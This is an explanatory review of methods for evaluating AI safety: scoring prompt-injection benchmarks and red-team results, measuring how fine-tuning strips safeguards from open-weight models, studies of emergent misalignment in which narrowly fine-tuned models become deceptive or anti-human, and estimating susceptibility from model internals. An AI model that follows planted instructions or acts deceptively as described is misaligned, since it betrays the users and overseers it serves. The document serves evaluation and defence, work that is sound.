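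A system under attack may fail for reasons unrelated to the attack. In *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026) describe an assistant that rates the severity of security alerts and can be misled by text planted in the material it retrieves. They count a failure as a successful attack only if the attacker has a feasible route, the assumptions about what the attacker can do are stated, and the system's observable behaviour defeats its purpose. The evaluator also needs a control run without the planted text, since the assistant may underrate some serious alerts even without it.

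### Three rates

AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, established a common way to score such tests. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a test of agents that manage computer networks, places it among the influential early benchmarks. AgentDojo pairs a task from the user with a task from the attacker, and software checks whether the agent has completed each. Evaluators can then report three rates:

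- $U_0$, how often the agent completes the user's task without an attack.
- $U_1$, how often it completes the user's task under attack.
- $A$, how often it achieves the attacker's goal, usually called the attack success rate.

An agent can complete both tasks in one run, so $U_1$ and $A$ may add up to more than 100%. Three invented agents show why an evaluator needs all the rates:

| Agent | $U_0$ | $U_1$ | $A$ |
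|---|---|---|---|
| T | 90% | 80% | 18% |
| V | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| W | 5% | 5% | 0% |

Agent W has a perfect security record because it ignores everything its tools return, but this also means it can hardly do any work. The attack lowers V's task success by 15 points and T's by 10, even though the attacker achieves their goal less often against V.

V's lower attack success rate may also come from incompetence. To achieve the attacker's goal, an agent has to read the planted text, accept the instruction and then carry it out. If $r$ is the chance that it reads the text, $f$ the chance that it accepts the instruction after reading it, and $c$ the chance that it succeeds after accepting, then

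$$A = r \times f \times c.$$

Suppose system T always reads the text, accepts the instruction 20% of the time, and carries it out in 90% of those cases, so its attack success rate is 18%. System V reads the text 80% of the time, accepts the instruction in 50% of the cases where it reads it, and carries out only 25% of the instructions it accepts, so its rate is 10%. V looks more resistant, but it is two and a half times as likely to accept an instruction that it reads. If its developer made it better at carrying out instructions and changed nothing else, its attack success rate could rise to 40%.

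An evaluator can estimate the three parts separately. The agent's log shows whether it opened the planted text and whether it took a first step towards the attacker's goal. To measure $c$, the evaluator can give the agent the same goal as an ordinary request from its user. The agent may refuse a harmful goal, so a harmless one with the same steps works better. The evaluator can also avoid estimating $r$ by using only cases in which the agent is sure to meet the attack, as Anthropic does in its tests of browser agents.

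More capable agents may be better at recognising an attack, so they aren't necessarily more vulnerable. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models in 41,824 runs and found that greater capability did not by itself make them robust. Models rarely refused the planted instructions explicitly, so a failed attack is weak evidence that the agent recognised it. The agent may have overlooked the text or failed at another step.

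The scoring needs checking too. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) found programming errors and flawed measures of success in AgentDojo and similar benchmarks. A fairly simple defence that filters the inputs and outputs of an agent's tools achieved near-perfect results on these benchmarks. The researchers attribute this mainly to weak attacks and propose corrections to two of the benchmarks.

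### Repeated attempts

Attackers rarely have to stop after one attempt. If attempts are independent, a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes about a 10% chance of at least one success over 10 attempts and about 63% over 100. Attackers can also target many victims. At the same 1% rate, an email with planted instructions that reaches a thousand inboxes would succeed in about ten of them.

Real attempts aren't independent, because some situations are much easier to exploit than others. Suppose half of all situations give an attacker a 2% chance per attempt and the other half give none. The average chance is still 1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker succeeds in only 43% of situations.

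The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models. Strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within 10 attempts and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% within 10 and 99% within 100. Evaluators therefore have to measure the rate at each number of attempts rather than calculate it from the single-attempt rate. It also helps to report how many scenarios had at least one successful attack, because a low rate per attempt can come from a few weak scenarios or from slight weakness in all of them.

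If 6,000 independent attempts all fail, we can be 95% confident that the chance of success per attempt is below about 0.05%, but only for attempts of the same kind. After 6,000 attempts failed against an assistant built on Claude Opus 4.6 in a public challenge, the programmer Willison (2026) warned that someone with a more sophisticated approach could still get through.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

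*AutoPI* notes that most published attack success rates come from a fixed collection of attacks. An adaptive attacker observes what fails and tries something else. Suppose nine of the ten attacks in a test never work and the tenth works 30% of the time. The average success rate is 3%, but an attacker who finds the tenth will succeed 30% of the time. Developers can also train a model to resist well-known attacks without making it any better at resisting new ones.

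A public competition gives some idea of what human attackers can find. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports more than 271,000 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models. An attempt counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and met set criteria for concealing it. There were 8,648 successes, about 3% of attempts. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Participants could see the whole conversation, which real attackers usually can't.

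In the competition, attacks that worked on the most robust models also worked on other models 44–81% of the time, but attacks that worked on weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. A fixed collection of attacks drawn from weak models would therefore make strong models look safer than they are. Dziemian and colleagues also found that a model's family and training predicted its robustness better than its general capability did, which agrees with the result from *INFUSE*.

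### Recent results from developers

Developers publish some of their own results in system cards, documents that describe the tests they ran on a model before release. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports a test that Gray Swan ran with 1,804 attacks selected from its competitions. The attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of single attempts and within 15 attempts in 1.0% of cases, compared with 0.4% and 4.8% for Claude Opus 5. Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest attack success rate within 15 attempts, at 9.2%, and most models had rates between 24% and 53%.

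These comparisons aren't perfectly even. The Claude models ran with some of Anthropic's general safeguards, while the other companies' models may or may not have had their own. Models that participants had attacked directly also tend to do worse, because participants tailored their attacks to them, so Anthropic left those models out.

The same card contains an unusually direct demonstration of how much depends on the attacker. Gray Swan used an automated attacker called Shade on 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. It then repeated the test with a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. These are the results for models that reasoned before acting and had no safeguards designed specifically against injection:

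| Model | Older attacker: attempts that succeeded | Older attacker: scenarios breached | Stronger attacker: attempts that succeeded | Stronger attacker: scenarios breached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 31 of 40 | 56.9% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 31 of 40 | 86.9% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 27 of 40 | 90.9% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.5% | 36 of 40 |

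The stronger attacker changed the ranking as well as the rates. Opus 5 had looked more than three times as resistant as either Fable model, but it did worst against the stronger attacker. Anthropic had reported in July 2026 that Opus 5's largest improvements in agentic safety over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were in resistance to prompt injection. That may well be true of the attacks used at the time, but it did not predict how well Opus 5 would resist a stronger attacker.

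Both versions of Shade were trained on these same 40 scenarios, an advantage a real attacker would rarely have, so Anthropic treats the high rates as a stress test rather than a forecast. But the test was lenient in one way, because Gray Swan trained the older attacker against earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged on the new ones. An attacker who could adapt to the newest model might do even better.

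The figures for Fable 5.1 combine responses from two models, because Opus 4.8 answered any request that a safety filter flagged as related to cyberattacks. Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests in the older test and about 64% in the newer one, and every successful attack in the newer test was on a request it answered. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful attack. This is encouraging, but those requests weren't a random sample, since the filter had already removed the ones it flagged. To compare the two models, an evaluator would need to run both on all the requests with the filter off.

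Software that checks tool output for injections before the model acts on it reduced the stronger attacker's success rate per attempt from 56.9% to 12.8% for Fable 5.1 and from 90.9% to 18.2% for Opus 5. But with 200 attempts at each scenario, the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios for Fable 5.1 and in all 40 for Opus 5.

Results also vary with the kind of work an agent does. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% within 200. A later VentureBeat article, *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 in a web browser succeeded on 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. It contrasts this with OpenAI's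 system card for GPT-5.5, which covers only known attacks through connectors (links to outside services) and gives a robustness score instead of an attack success rate. Readers can't rank the two companies' models from these figures.

Even within one company's card, the coding, screen and browser tests use different tasks, attacks and tools, so any of these could explain a gap between their results. An evaluator could use a factorial design here too, placing the same harmless test instruction in a code file, a web page and a document on the screen, varying the user's task and the safeguards independently, and estimating the effect of each.

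## Testing how fine-tuning changes a model

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so its effects carry over into every later conversation or task, while an angry customer or a planted web page affects only one. Anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and nobody can recall the copies. Evaluators therefore measure tamper resistance, which is how well a model's safeguards survive changes to its weights or internal representations.

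A company that trains a model on its own harmless documents may accidentally weaken its safeguards, so that it refuses fewer dangerous requests afterwards. Other people remove safeguards deliberately. In both cases, the model could usually have given the harmful answers before, and the training only made it more likely to give them. But training can also teach a model something new, which changes its capability. An evaluator who only counts harmful answers before and after training can't tell whether the training changed what the model can do or only how readily it complies.

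### What to settle before training

The strength of a fine-tuning test depends on the number of training steps, the batch size, the data and the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. In each step, the software processes a batch of examples and then updates the weights once. A claim that a model resists 1,000 steps therefore means little unless the other three details are also reported. An attacker can try many settings and keep whichever works best, so the evaluator has to try many too. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that research on defences often reports resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps. The best defences resisted only several hundred steps when outside teams tested them.

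A control helps to separate the causes. Training the same model for the same number of steps on harmless text shows how much damage any training does, and the additional change with harmful text is the effect of the content. The evaluator also has to decide which behaviour to measure and how much ability the model must keep. Hossain and colleagues' benchmark, TamperBench, settles these matters as follows:

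| Item | Choice in TamperBench |
|---|---|
| Access | Full access to weights and internal representations |
| Data | 1,350 training examples, harmful or harmless |
| Length of training | A limit of between 16 and 1,024 steps |
| Search | 40 trials of different training settings for each pair of model and tampering method |
| Behaviour | Harmful answers, scored from 0 to 1 |
| Ability retained | At most a 10% relative loss on MMLU-Pro |

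The harmfulness score comes from StrongREJECT, a set of dangerous requests with an automatic grader that judges whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. Because the 10% limit is relative, a model that starts at 50% must still score at least 45%.

### Twenty-one models, nine kinds of tampering

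Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B to which other researchers had added defences. The team used nine kinds of tampering. Six were forms of fine-tuning on harmful material, two were fine-tuning on harmless text, and the ninth altered the model's internal representations as it ran. The ninth required so much computation that the team used one published setting instead of searching over settings.

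The score reported for each pair is the highest harmfulness score among the trials that stayed within the ability limit. Every model had at least one score above 0.74. Among the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the highest scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. Smaller trials on larger models gave no sign that size protects them. Scores reached 0.88 for Qwen3 32B and 0.93 for Llama 3 70B.

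Fine-tuning on harmless text did much less damage. Llama 3 8B averaged 0.35 after the two kinds of harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after the malicious kinds. But the researchers searched for the most harmful result in both cases, so 0.35 is closer to a bad accidental outcome than a typical one.

These scores were measured after tampering, so they reflect both the effect of the tampering and how weak a model's safeguards were to begin with. Mistral 7B Instruct reached 0.90, among the highest scores in the study, but it had already scored 0.64 before tampering.

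A defended model can look highly resistant to a weak fine-tuning attack but much less resistant to a stronger one. Hossain and colleagues tuned one defence, Booster, against a weak attack of at most 64 steps in which only 2% of the data was harmful. On Qwen3 8B, Booster cut the score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength fine-tuning, every defended model in the same experiment scored at least 0.82.

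### When a damaged model looks dangerous

Training that is aggressive enough to remove every refusal can also make the model much less capable. Without the ability limit, the most harmful setting for Qwen3 8B cut its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. Random guessing on a test with ten options per question gives about 10%. The grader rewards answers that sound specific and convincing, which a model can produce while getting the facts wrong. Such a model would get a high harmfulness score but might be of little use to anyone planning harm.

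Suppose a model starts at 50% accuracy, and three training settings produce harmfulness scores of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.70, with accuracies of 15%, 46% and 50% respectively. An evaluator who excludes settings that reduce accuracy by more than 10% would report 0.85, the highest remaining score. Without that limit, the evaluator would report 0.95.

The limit is only as reliable as the test used to measure ability. Hossain and colleagues used 560 questions, which gives a standard error of about 2 points for a model scoring near 50%, so some settings will land on the wrong side of a 5-point limit by chance. General knowledge scores may also be a poor guide to the skill that matters. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10%, scores on tests of instruction-following, conversation, mathematics and coding usually fell by as much, but scores on a test of biology research skills did not follow MMLU-Pro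 at all.

Here too, low ability can look like resistance. After malicious tampering, the smallest Qwen3 base model had an average harmfulness of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the 8-billion-parameter version. The two refused about equally often (12% and 10% of the time), but the small model's harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing. A defence called TAR lowered Llama 3 8B's worst-case score by 0.12, but even before tampering, the defended model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the original. The limit doesn't detect this because it compares each tampered model with its own starting point. Evaluators should therefore publish a model's starting ability as well as how much ability it loses.

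### Worst case or average

Hossain and colleagues treat the average score across malicious attacks as a rough guide to how much an attacker would need to search for an effective method. Qwen3 4B averaged 0.76, and its base version, which has had no post-training, averaged 0.84. Their worst-case scores were closer, at 0.85 and 0.89. Post-training seems to have made this model somewhat harder to tamper with by most methods, but it makes little difference to an attacker who finds the best one. The Llama models showed the opposite pattern, with the post-trained versions scoring higher, mainly because they wrote better answers when they complied.

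The average also doesn't reflect a typical trial, because nearly every score in it is the best of up to 40. Weak attacks on the list also pull the average down, as they do with prompt injections. The worst case is only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve, since a stronger attack may exist. It is still the more relevant number for an open-weight release, because one successful attacker can share the altered weights with everyone else.

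### Hidden ability and missing ability

TamperBench tests whether a model keeps refusing. A developer could instead try to make sure the model has no dangerous abilities. To find out whether a safeguard makes the model refuse or removes an ability, an evaluator can look at how the ability comes back during fine-tuning.

Suppose two models both score 25% on a chemistry quiz, the score expected from guessing. The evaluator fine-tunes each on half of the facts and tests it on the other half. One model rises to 70% on the untrained half, so it must have learned many of those facts before fine-tuning. The other rises to 30%. Fine-tuning probably taught it something about the subject or about taking quizzes, but there was little earlier learning to uncover. Since learning some facts can make others easier to work out, the evaluator should also run the test on a model that was certainly never trained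 on the subject.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents related to potentially dangerous biology. The strongest filter removed every document that contained enough terms from a list of keywords, about 8% of the main training data. They then tested the models on harmless questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. When the filtered models had to judge each possible answer separately, they did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

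For comparison, the researchers took the unfiltered model and applied circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. Before any tampering, filtering and circuit breaking looked about equally good. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to the subject. The circuit-broken model soon recovered its knowledge of the subject, but the filtered models' scores didn't change. The Wikipedia text could hardly have taught the circuit-broken model those facts, so circuit breaking must have hidden them.

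O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models directly on scientific text about the filtered subject. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the post-training methods withstood. This resistance is somewhat different from what TamperBench measures, because the training mostly teaches a filtered model the missing subject. The result therefore depends on how slowly the model learns as well as how well a safeguard survives.

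### How far filtering can go

A model that lacks a fact can still use it if the fact is in the prompt. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking prevented the models from using the passage this way, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. But no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and such a passage together.

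O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many, because anyone who can run 100 can probably run several thousand more. They suggest that good training data may be the real obstacle, since the proxy dataset and its test questions cost over $200,000 to make. Their evidence comes from models of one size, without chat training, and from multiple-choice questions, which can be easy to game. On the original test, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so the researchers removed questions whose answers models could guess from the options alone.

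Filtering training data seems to work much less well for tendencies than for knowledge. Models trained on data without toxic text are not consistently harder to make toxic by fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or to attempt a harmful request.

A newer objection to the fine-tuning result is that a model's weights can be rewritten in an equivalent form that leaves every answer unchanged but changes how fast the model learns. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, did this to O'Brien and colleagues' models. Once rewritten, the filtered model reached nearly the same accuracy on its training questions as the unfiltered one in the same number of steps. Rewriting the unfiltered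 model instead made it slower to learn than the original filtered model, even though the unfiltered model's training data had included all the biology. They conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once the form of the weights is taken into account.

The data don't fully support that conclusion. On held-out questions, rewriting the filtered model narrowed its gap to the unfiltered one from about 15 points to 6, and the remaining gap may be real. The experiment ran for 293 steps, far fewer than 10,000, with three repeats, and the mathematical argument covers only the simplest training algorithm. Rewriting also can't affect a model's knowledge before fine-tuning, so it doesn't weaken the evidence that filtered models lack that knowledge at the start. The experiment does show that slow relearning alone doesn't prove that information is missing. An evaluator who wants to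 use learning speed as evidence should try several equivalent forms of each model and report the fastest.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents, and finds that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. That trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that slip through, and the paper recommends against relying on filtering alone. *DETER* (2026) describes a method that uses the excluded data during pre-training to periodically update the model so that it suppresses the unwanted subject. This is meant to make the subject harder to teach later.

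### Do models spring back?

Safeguards added in post-training are often easy to undo. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general explanation, the elasticity hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a pre-trained model tends to keep its original behaviour when developers try to change it (resistance), and the more they change it, the faster it reverts when later training pushes the other way (rebound).

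The hypothesis rests on the relative amounts of data. Let $N_{\text{pre}}$ and $N_{\text{align}}$ be the amounts used in pre-training and in alignment, the training meant to make the model behave as people want. Let $\Delta_{\text{pre}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{align}}$ be how far a small amount of further training moves the model from the behaviour in each dataset. Then, roughly,

$$N_{\text{pre}}\,\Delta_{\text{pre}} \approx N_{\text{align}}\,\Delta_{\text{align}}.$$

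If pre-training used 1,000 times as much data as alignment training, the aligned behaviour shifts about 1,000 times as far as the pre-trained behaviour. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the softer one stretches more. They derive the result by treating the model as if it had learned from all the data together, but developers train on one dataset after another. They also assume a particular statistical distribution for the data, which they name as their main theoretical limitation.

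Researchers tested for resistance by fine-tuning a pre-trained model on a dataset in three equal parts and saving a copy after each part. They then collected each copy's answers to new prompts. In forward training, they trained an earlier copy on a later copy's answers, and in inverse training, they trained a later copy on an earlier copy's answers. They measured the training loss, which is lower when a model predicts the target text better.

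| Llama 2 7B, general instructions | Forward loss | Inverse loss |
|---|---|---|
| Between copies 1 and 2 | 0.202 | 0.159 |
| Between copies 2 and 3 | 0.214 | 0.195 |
| Between copies 1 and 3 | 0.235 | 0.167 |

The inverse loss was lower in all 27 comparisons across three models and three datasets, although the smallest difference was only 0.0002. The earlier copies' answers may have been more predictable, in which case any model would have a lower loss on them, whether or not it was returning to an earlier state. Training an unrelated model on both sets of answers would show how much of the difference comes from the text.

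The rebound experiment is easier to interpret. Ji and colleagues trained copies of two small models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of desirable behaviour, such as safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The copies with more desirable training started out better, fell faster and ended up worse. Their higher starting point could explain the faster fall, since they had further to fall, but it doesn't explain why they finished below the others. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pre-training.

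Later work has looked for the training examples that cause the return. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, took 15,000 harmless instructions and calculated how much training on each one would change the model's weights. They then fine-tuned models on 3,000 instructions chosen in different ways and measured how often harmful requests succeeded.

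| Training examples | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Calling for moderate changes | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Chosen at random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Calling for the largest changes | 18.4% | 15.1% |

"3,000 harmless examples" does not fully describe a dose, because different sets of that size had different effects. The examples that called for the largest changes left the models closest to their pre-trained behaviour, as elasticity predicts. But many of those examples were questions with very short answers, whereas the models usually wrote at length, so some of the effect may come from the format. Bach and colleagues also checked whether these examples pushed the weights back towards their pre-trained values, and found only modest correlations of 0.18 to 0.41, confined to the models' final layers.

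*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) recasts the hypothesis in terms of two opposing forces, a driving force from the new data and a rebound force from the model's existing state. The theory predicts that the rebound depends on how narrow the trained behaviour is. The experiments use models without post-training, so that earlier alignment can't confuse the results. There is now reasonable evidence that models often drift back towards earlier behaviour, but much less for the proposed law about quantities of data.

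### Narrow training, broad change

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that has nothing to do with the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it sometimes gave violent or anti-human answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on other narrow datasets, such as bad medical or financial advice, has since produced it too.

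The most recent comparison of models comes from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. For each dataset, they left out test questions from the same subject area, since a model trained to give bad medical advice would be expected to give more of it. If $r$ is the rate of a behaviour before training and $r'$ the rate afterwards, the shift is

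$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r},$$

which is the share of the remaining room that the model used up. They measured ability separately, as the average change on three tests.

| Model | Average shift | Shift in deception | Change in ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
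| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

Models trained on the same prompts with good answers hardly shifted, so the bad answers caused the shift. Ministral's score is less certain because the model also lost ability, and a less able model gives more wrong answers that a grader may count as misaligned. The researchers excluded incoherent replies, and Qwen3 8B's share of coherent replies fell by about 27 percentage points, so its shift describes only the replies that still made sense.

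The large shifts in deception also need careful interpretation, because the models already behaved deceptively in 46–70% of cases before training. That left little room for an increase, so Gemma 4's shift of 0.425 corresponds to a rise of only about 13 to 23 percentage points. Still, Gemma 4 looks nearly unaffected on average, so an average can hide a change like this. Most earlier studies used a single misalignment rate, often from only eight questions. Domingues and colleagues found that among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

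Qwen3.8's near-zero shift may be due to less effective fine-tuning rather than resistance to influence. The researchers used a common technique that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Qwen3.8 has an unusual architecture, and in 48 of its 64 layers the technique didn't reach the part that combines information from different positions in the text. Training all of the model's weights would help settle the question.

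### Does size make it worse?

Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between misalignment and model size, but Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found a strong one in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They trained GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, and counted only the difference between the two as emergent misalignment. GPT-4o showed the effect. Among the open models, only DeepSeek V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3 235B showed it in both training runs, while three others showed it in one. The correlation between misalignment and model size was 0.67 after training on code and 0.90 after training on reckless medical advice.

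The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the largest model in Domingues and colleagues' study has 70 billion parameters, while the correlation for code comes mainly from models above 200 billion. The studies also agree about insecure code in smaller models. After training on it, Domingues and colleagues' models had an average misalignment rate of zero on the eight standard questions, although discrimination rose on the fuller test. The choice of data matters a great deal, since medical advice misaligned all 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on it. Both studies have few models and few training runs, so neither ranking is settled. So far, the largest recorded effects for code are in very large models. Among the mid-sized models in the broader test, the largest effects are in Ministral 3 14B and Llama 3.3 70B.

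The amount of training matters too. In Schreiber and Goldstein's code experiments, misalignment usually appeared late, after the model had nearly mastered the task. In five of the seven runs that showed misalignment, stopping early kept at least 90% of the task performance with no detectable misalignment. Early stopping never worked in the medical advice experiments, where broad misalignment appeared much sooner. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that trying different learning schedules produced no strong runs that were better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. This doesn't strictly conflict with the code results, because a model can master a task before its training loss stops falling.

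A fine-tuning test can easily give a false impression of resistance. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice didn't bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid improvement disappeared and they could misalign the model again. They tested only one model, but matching answer lengths is an easy control for any study that compares two sets of training data.

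## Estimating susceptibility from a model's internals

All the tests described so far apply an influence and record what changes. This is slow for fine-tuning because every combination of data, dose and settings needs its own training run. Predicting the model's response from measurements of the untouched model would save a lot of work. Some researchers borrow a method from physics to estimate how a network would respond to a small change in its training data. Others use the geometry of a model's internal activity to predict the effects of altering that activity directly.

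### A definition from physics

A material's magnetic susceptibility is the rate at which its magnetisation changes as a weak external field grows. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a similar rate for neural networks, in which a change in the training data replaces the field.

They consider a cloud of networks with slightly different weights $w$, rather than one trained network. If $L(w)$ is the loss on the training data, each network in the cloud has a probability proportional to $\exp(-n\beta L(w))$, multiplied by a factor that favours weights close to the trained ones. Networks with lower loss are therefore more common, and a larger $n\beta$ makes the cloud tighter. Let $\phi(w)$ be any quantity that depends on the weights, and $\langle\phi\rangle_h$ its average over the cloud when a fraction $h$ of the training data comes from a new source, such as legal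 text. The susceptibility is

$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\langle\phi\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0} = -\operatorname{Cov}\big[\phi,\ \Delta L\big],$$

where $\Delta L(w)$ is a network's loss on the new source minus its loss on the ordinary data. The covariance is an average over the original cloud, so nobody has to train on the new data to calculate it.

This works because a small shift only changes how common each network in the cloud is. It multiplies a network's probability by roughly $\exp(-n\beta h\,\Delta L(w))$, so networks that do relatively well on legal text become more common. The average of $\phi$ rises if those networks also tend to have a high $\phi$, and stays the same if $\phi$ has no relation to $\Delta L$.

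### One parameter, two stiffnesses

Suppose a model has a single parameter $w$ and its loss is $kw^2/2$, where $k$ is the curvature. A small push $h$ changes the loss to $kw^2/2 - hw$ and moves its minimum from 0 to $h/k$, so the parameter moves by $1/k$ for each unit of push.

The cloud around the unpushed valley is a bell curve with variance $1/(n\beta k)$. Multiplying that by $n\beta$ gives $1/k$ again. With $n\beta = 100$:

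| Stiffness $k$ | Movement per unit of push | Variance without a push | Variance × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.02 | 2 |

A parameter that wanders widely when nothing is pushing it is also easy to push. (Baker and colleagues divide by $n\beta$, so their $\chi$ would be the variance itself. *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) keeps the scaling factor and defines susceptibility as inverse temperature times variance.)

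In this valley the prediction holds for a push of any size, but real loss curves aren't so regular. Suppose the stiffness is 4 near the bottom, but beyond $w=1$ the sides have a constant slope of 4. A push of 3 moves the lowest point by 0.75, as predicted. A push of 5 exceeds the slope everywhere, so the parameter never settles. We couldn't predict this from a tight cloud near the bottom.

### What the method has done in small models

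Researchers sample the cloud by starting at the trained weights and taking many small training steps with random noise added. Successive samples resemble each other, and Baker and colleagues say that the effect of the sampling settings is poorly understood. The size of $\chi$ also depends on the units of $h$. Replacing 1% of the data with legal text may be a bigger disturbance than replacing 1% with patents, so comparing magnitudes requires the same dose, as it does for other influences.

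Baker and colleagues studied a language model with 3 million parameters. For $\phi$ they used the loss when only one attention head (a part that moves information between positions in the text) could vary, so their $\chi$ describes a component's response, not a behaviour such as refusing a request. The pattern of responses separated the heads that continue repeated sequences from the rest, in agreement with earlier work, and did so in four separately trained models. However, this pattern accounted for less than 2% of the variation in responses, while at least 95% came from a response that all the heads shared.

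*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) found 510 groups of similar responses in a 14-million-parameter model, such as responses to closing punctuation in mathematics. Half of the groups matched features that a different method had found, and the groups remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

Retraining is a harder test because the estimate has to predict something. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) reversed the calculation, starting from a desired change and solving for the training data that should produce it. In the 3-million-parameter model, they could speed up or delay the formation of the circuit that continues repeated sequences. In a bracket task, models could fit all the training examples with either of two rules, checking that the brackets were properly nested or only counting them. Reweighting the examples changed the share of models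 that learned each rule.

Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, trained a 15-million-parameter model on grids in which occupied squares always formed a path from bottom to top. Their estimates implied that sparser grids would make the path rule easier to learn. When they retrained the model with more of the sparse grids, it learned faster.

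### Correcting a reward model

In *Patterning in Practice* (September 2026), Wang, Donoway and Murfet applied the method to Gemma 2 9B, which is several hundred times larger than most of the models above. They trained it as a reward model, which developers use to score replies when training other models. Reward models often prefer long, heavily formatted replies. They estimated how giving more weight to each of 74,508 training pairs would affect this bias, solved for weights that should reduce it, and retrained the model on the reweighted pairs.

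| Test questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Style favours the right reply | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Style is the same | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Style favours the wrong reply | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| Overall | 66.9% | 66.4% |

The model came to rely less on style, but it didn't become more accurate overall. Reweighting by length alone did far worse, so the estimates did more than penalise long replies. They also helped explain why reweighting lowered accuracy by 44 points on safe requests that a model should answer, in cases where style favoured the right reply. Wang and colleagues suspected the cause was 2,112 training pairs in which a short refusal was the worse reply. Restoring those pairs to normal weight removed about two thirds of the fall.

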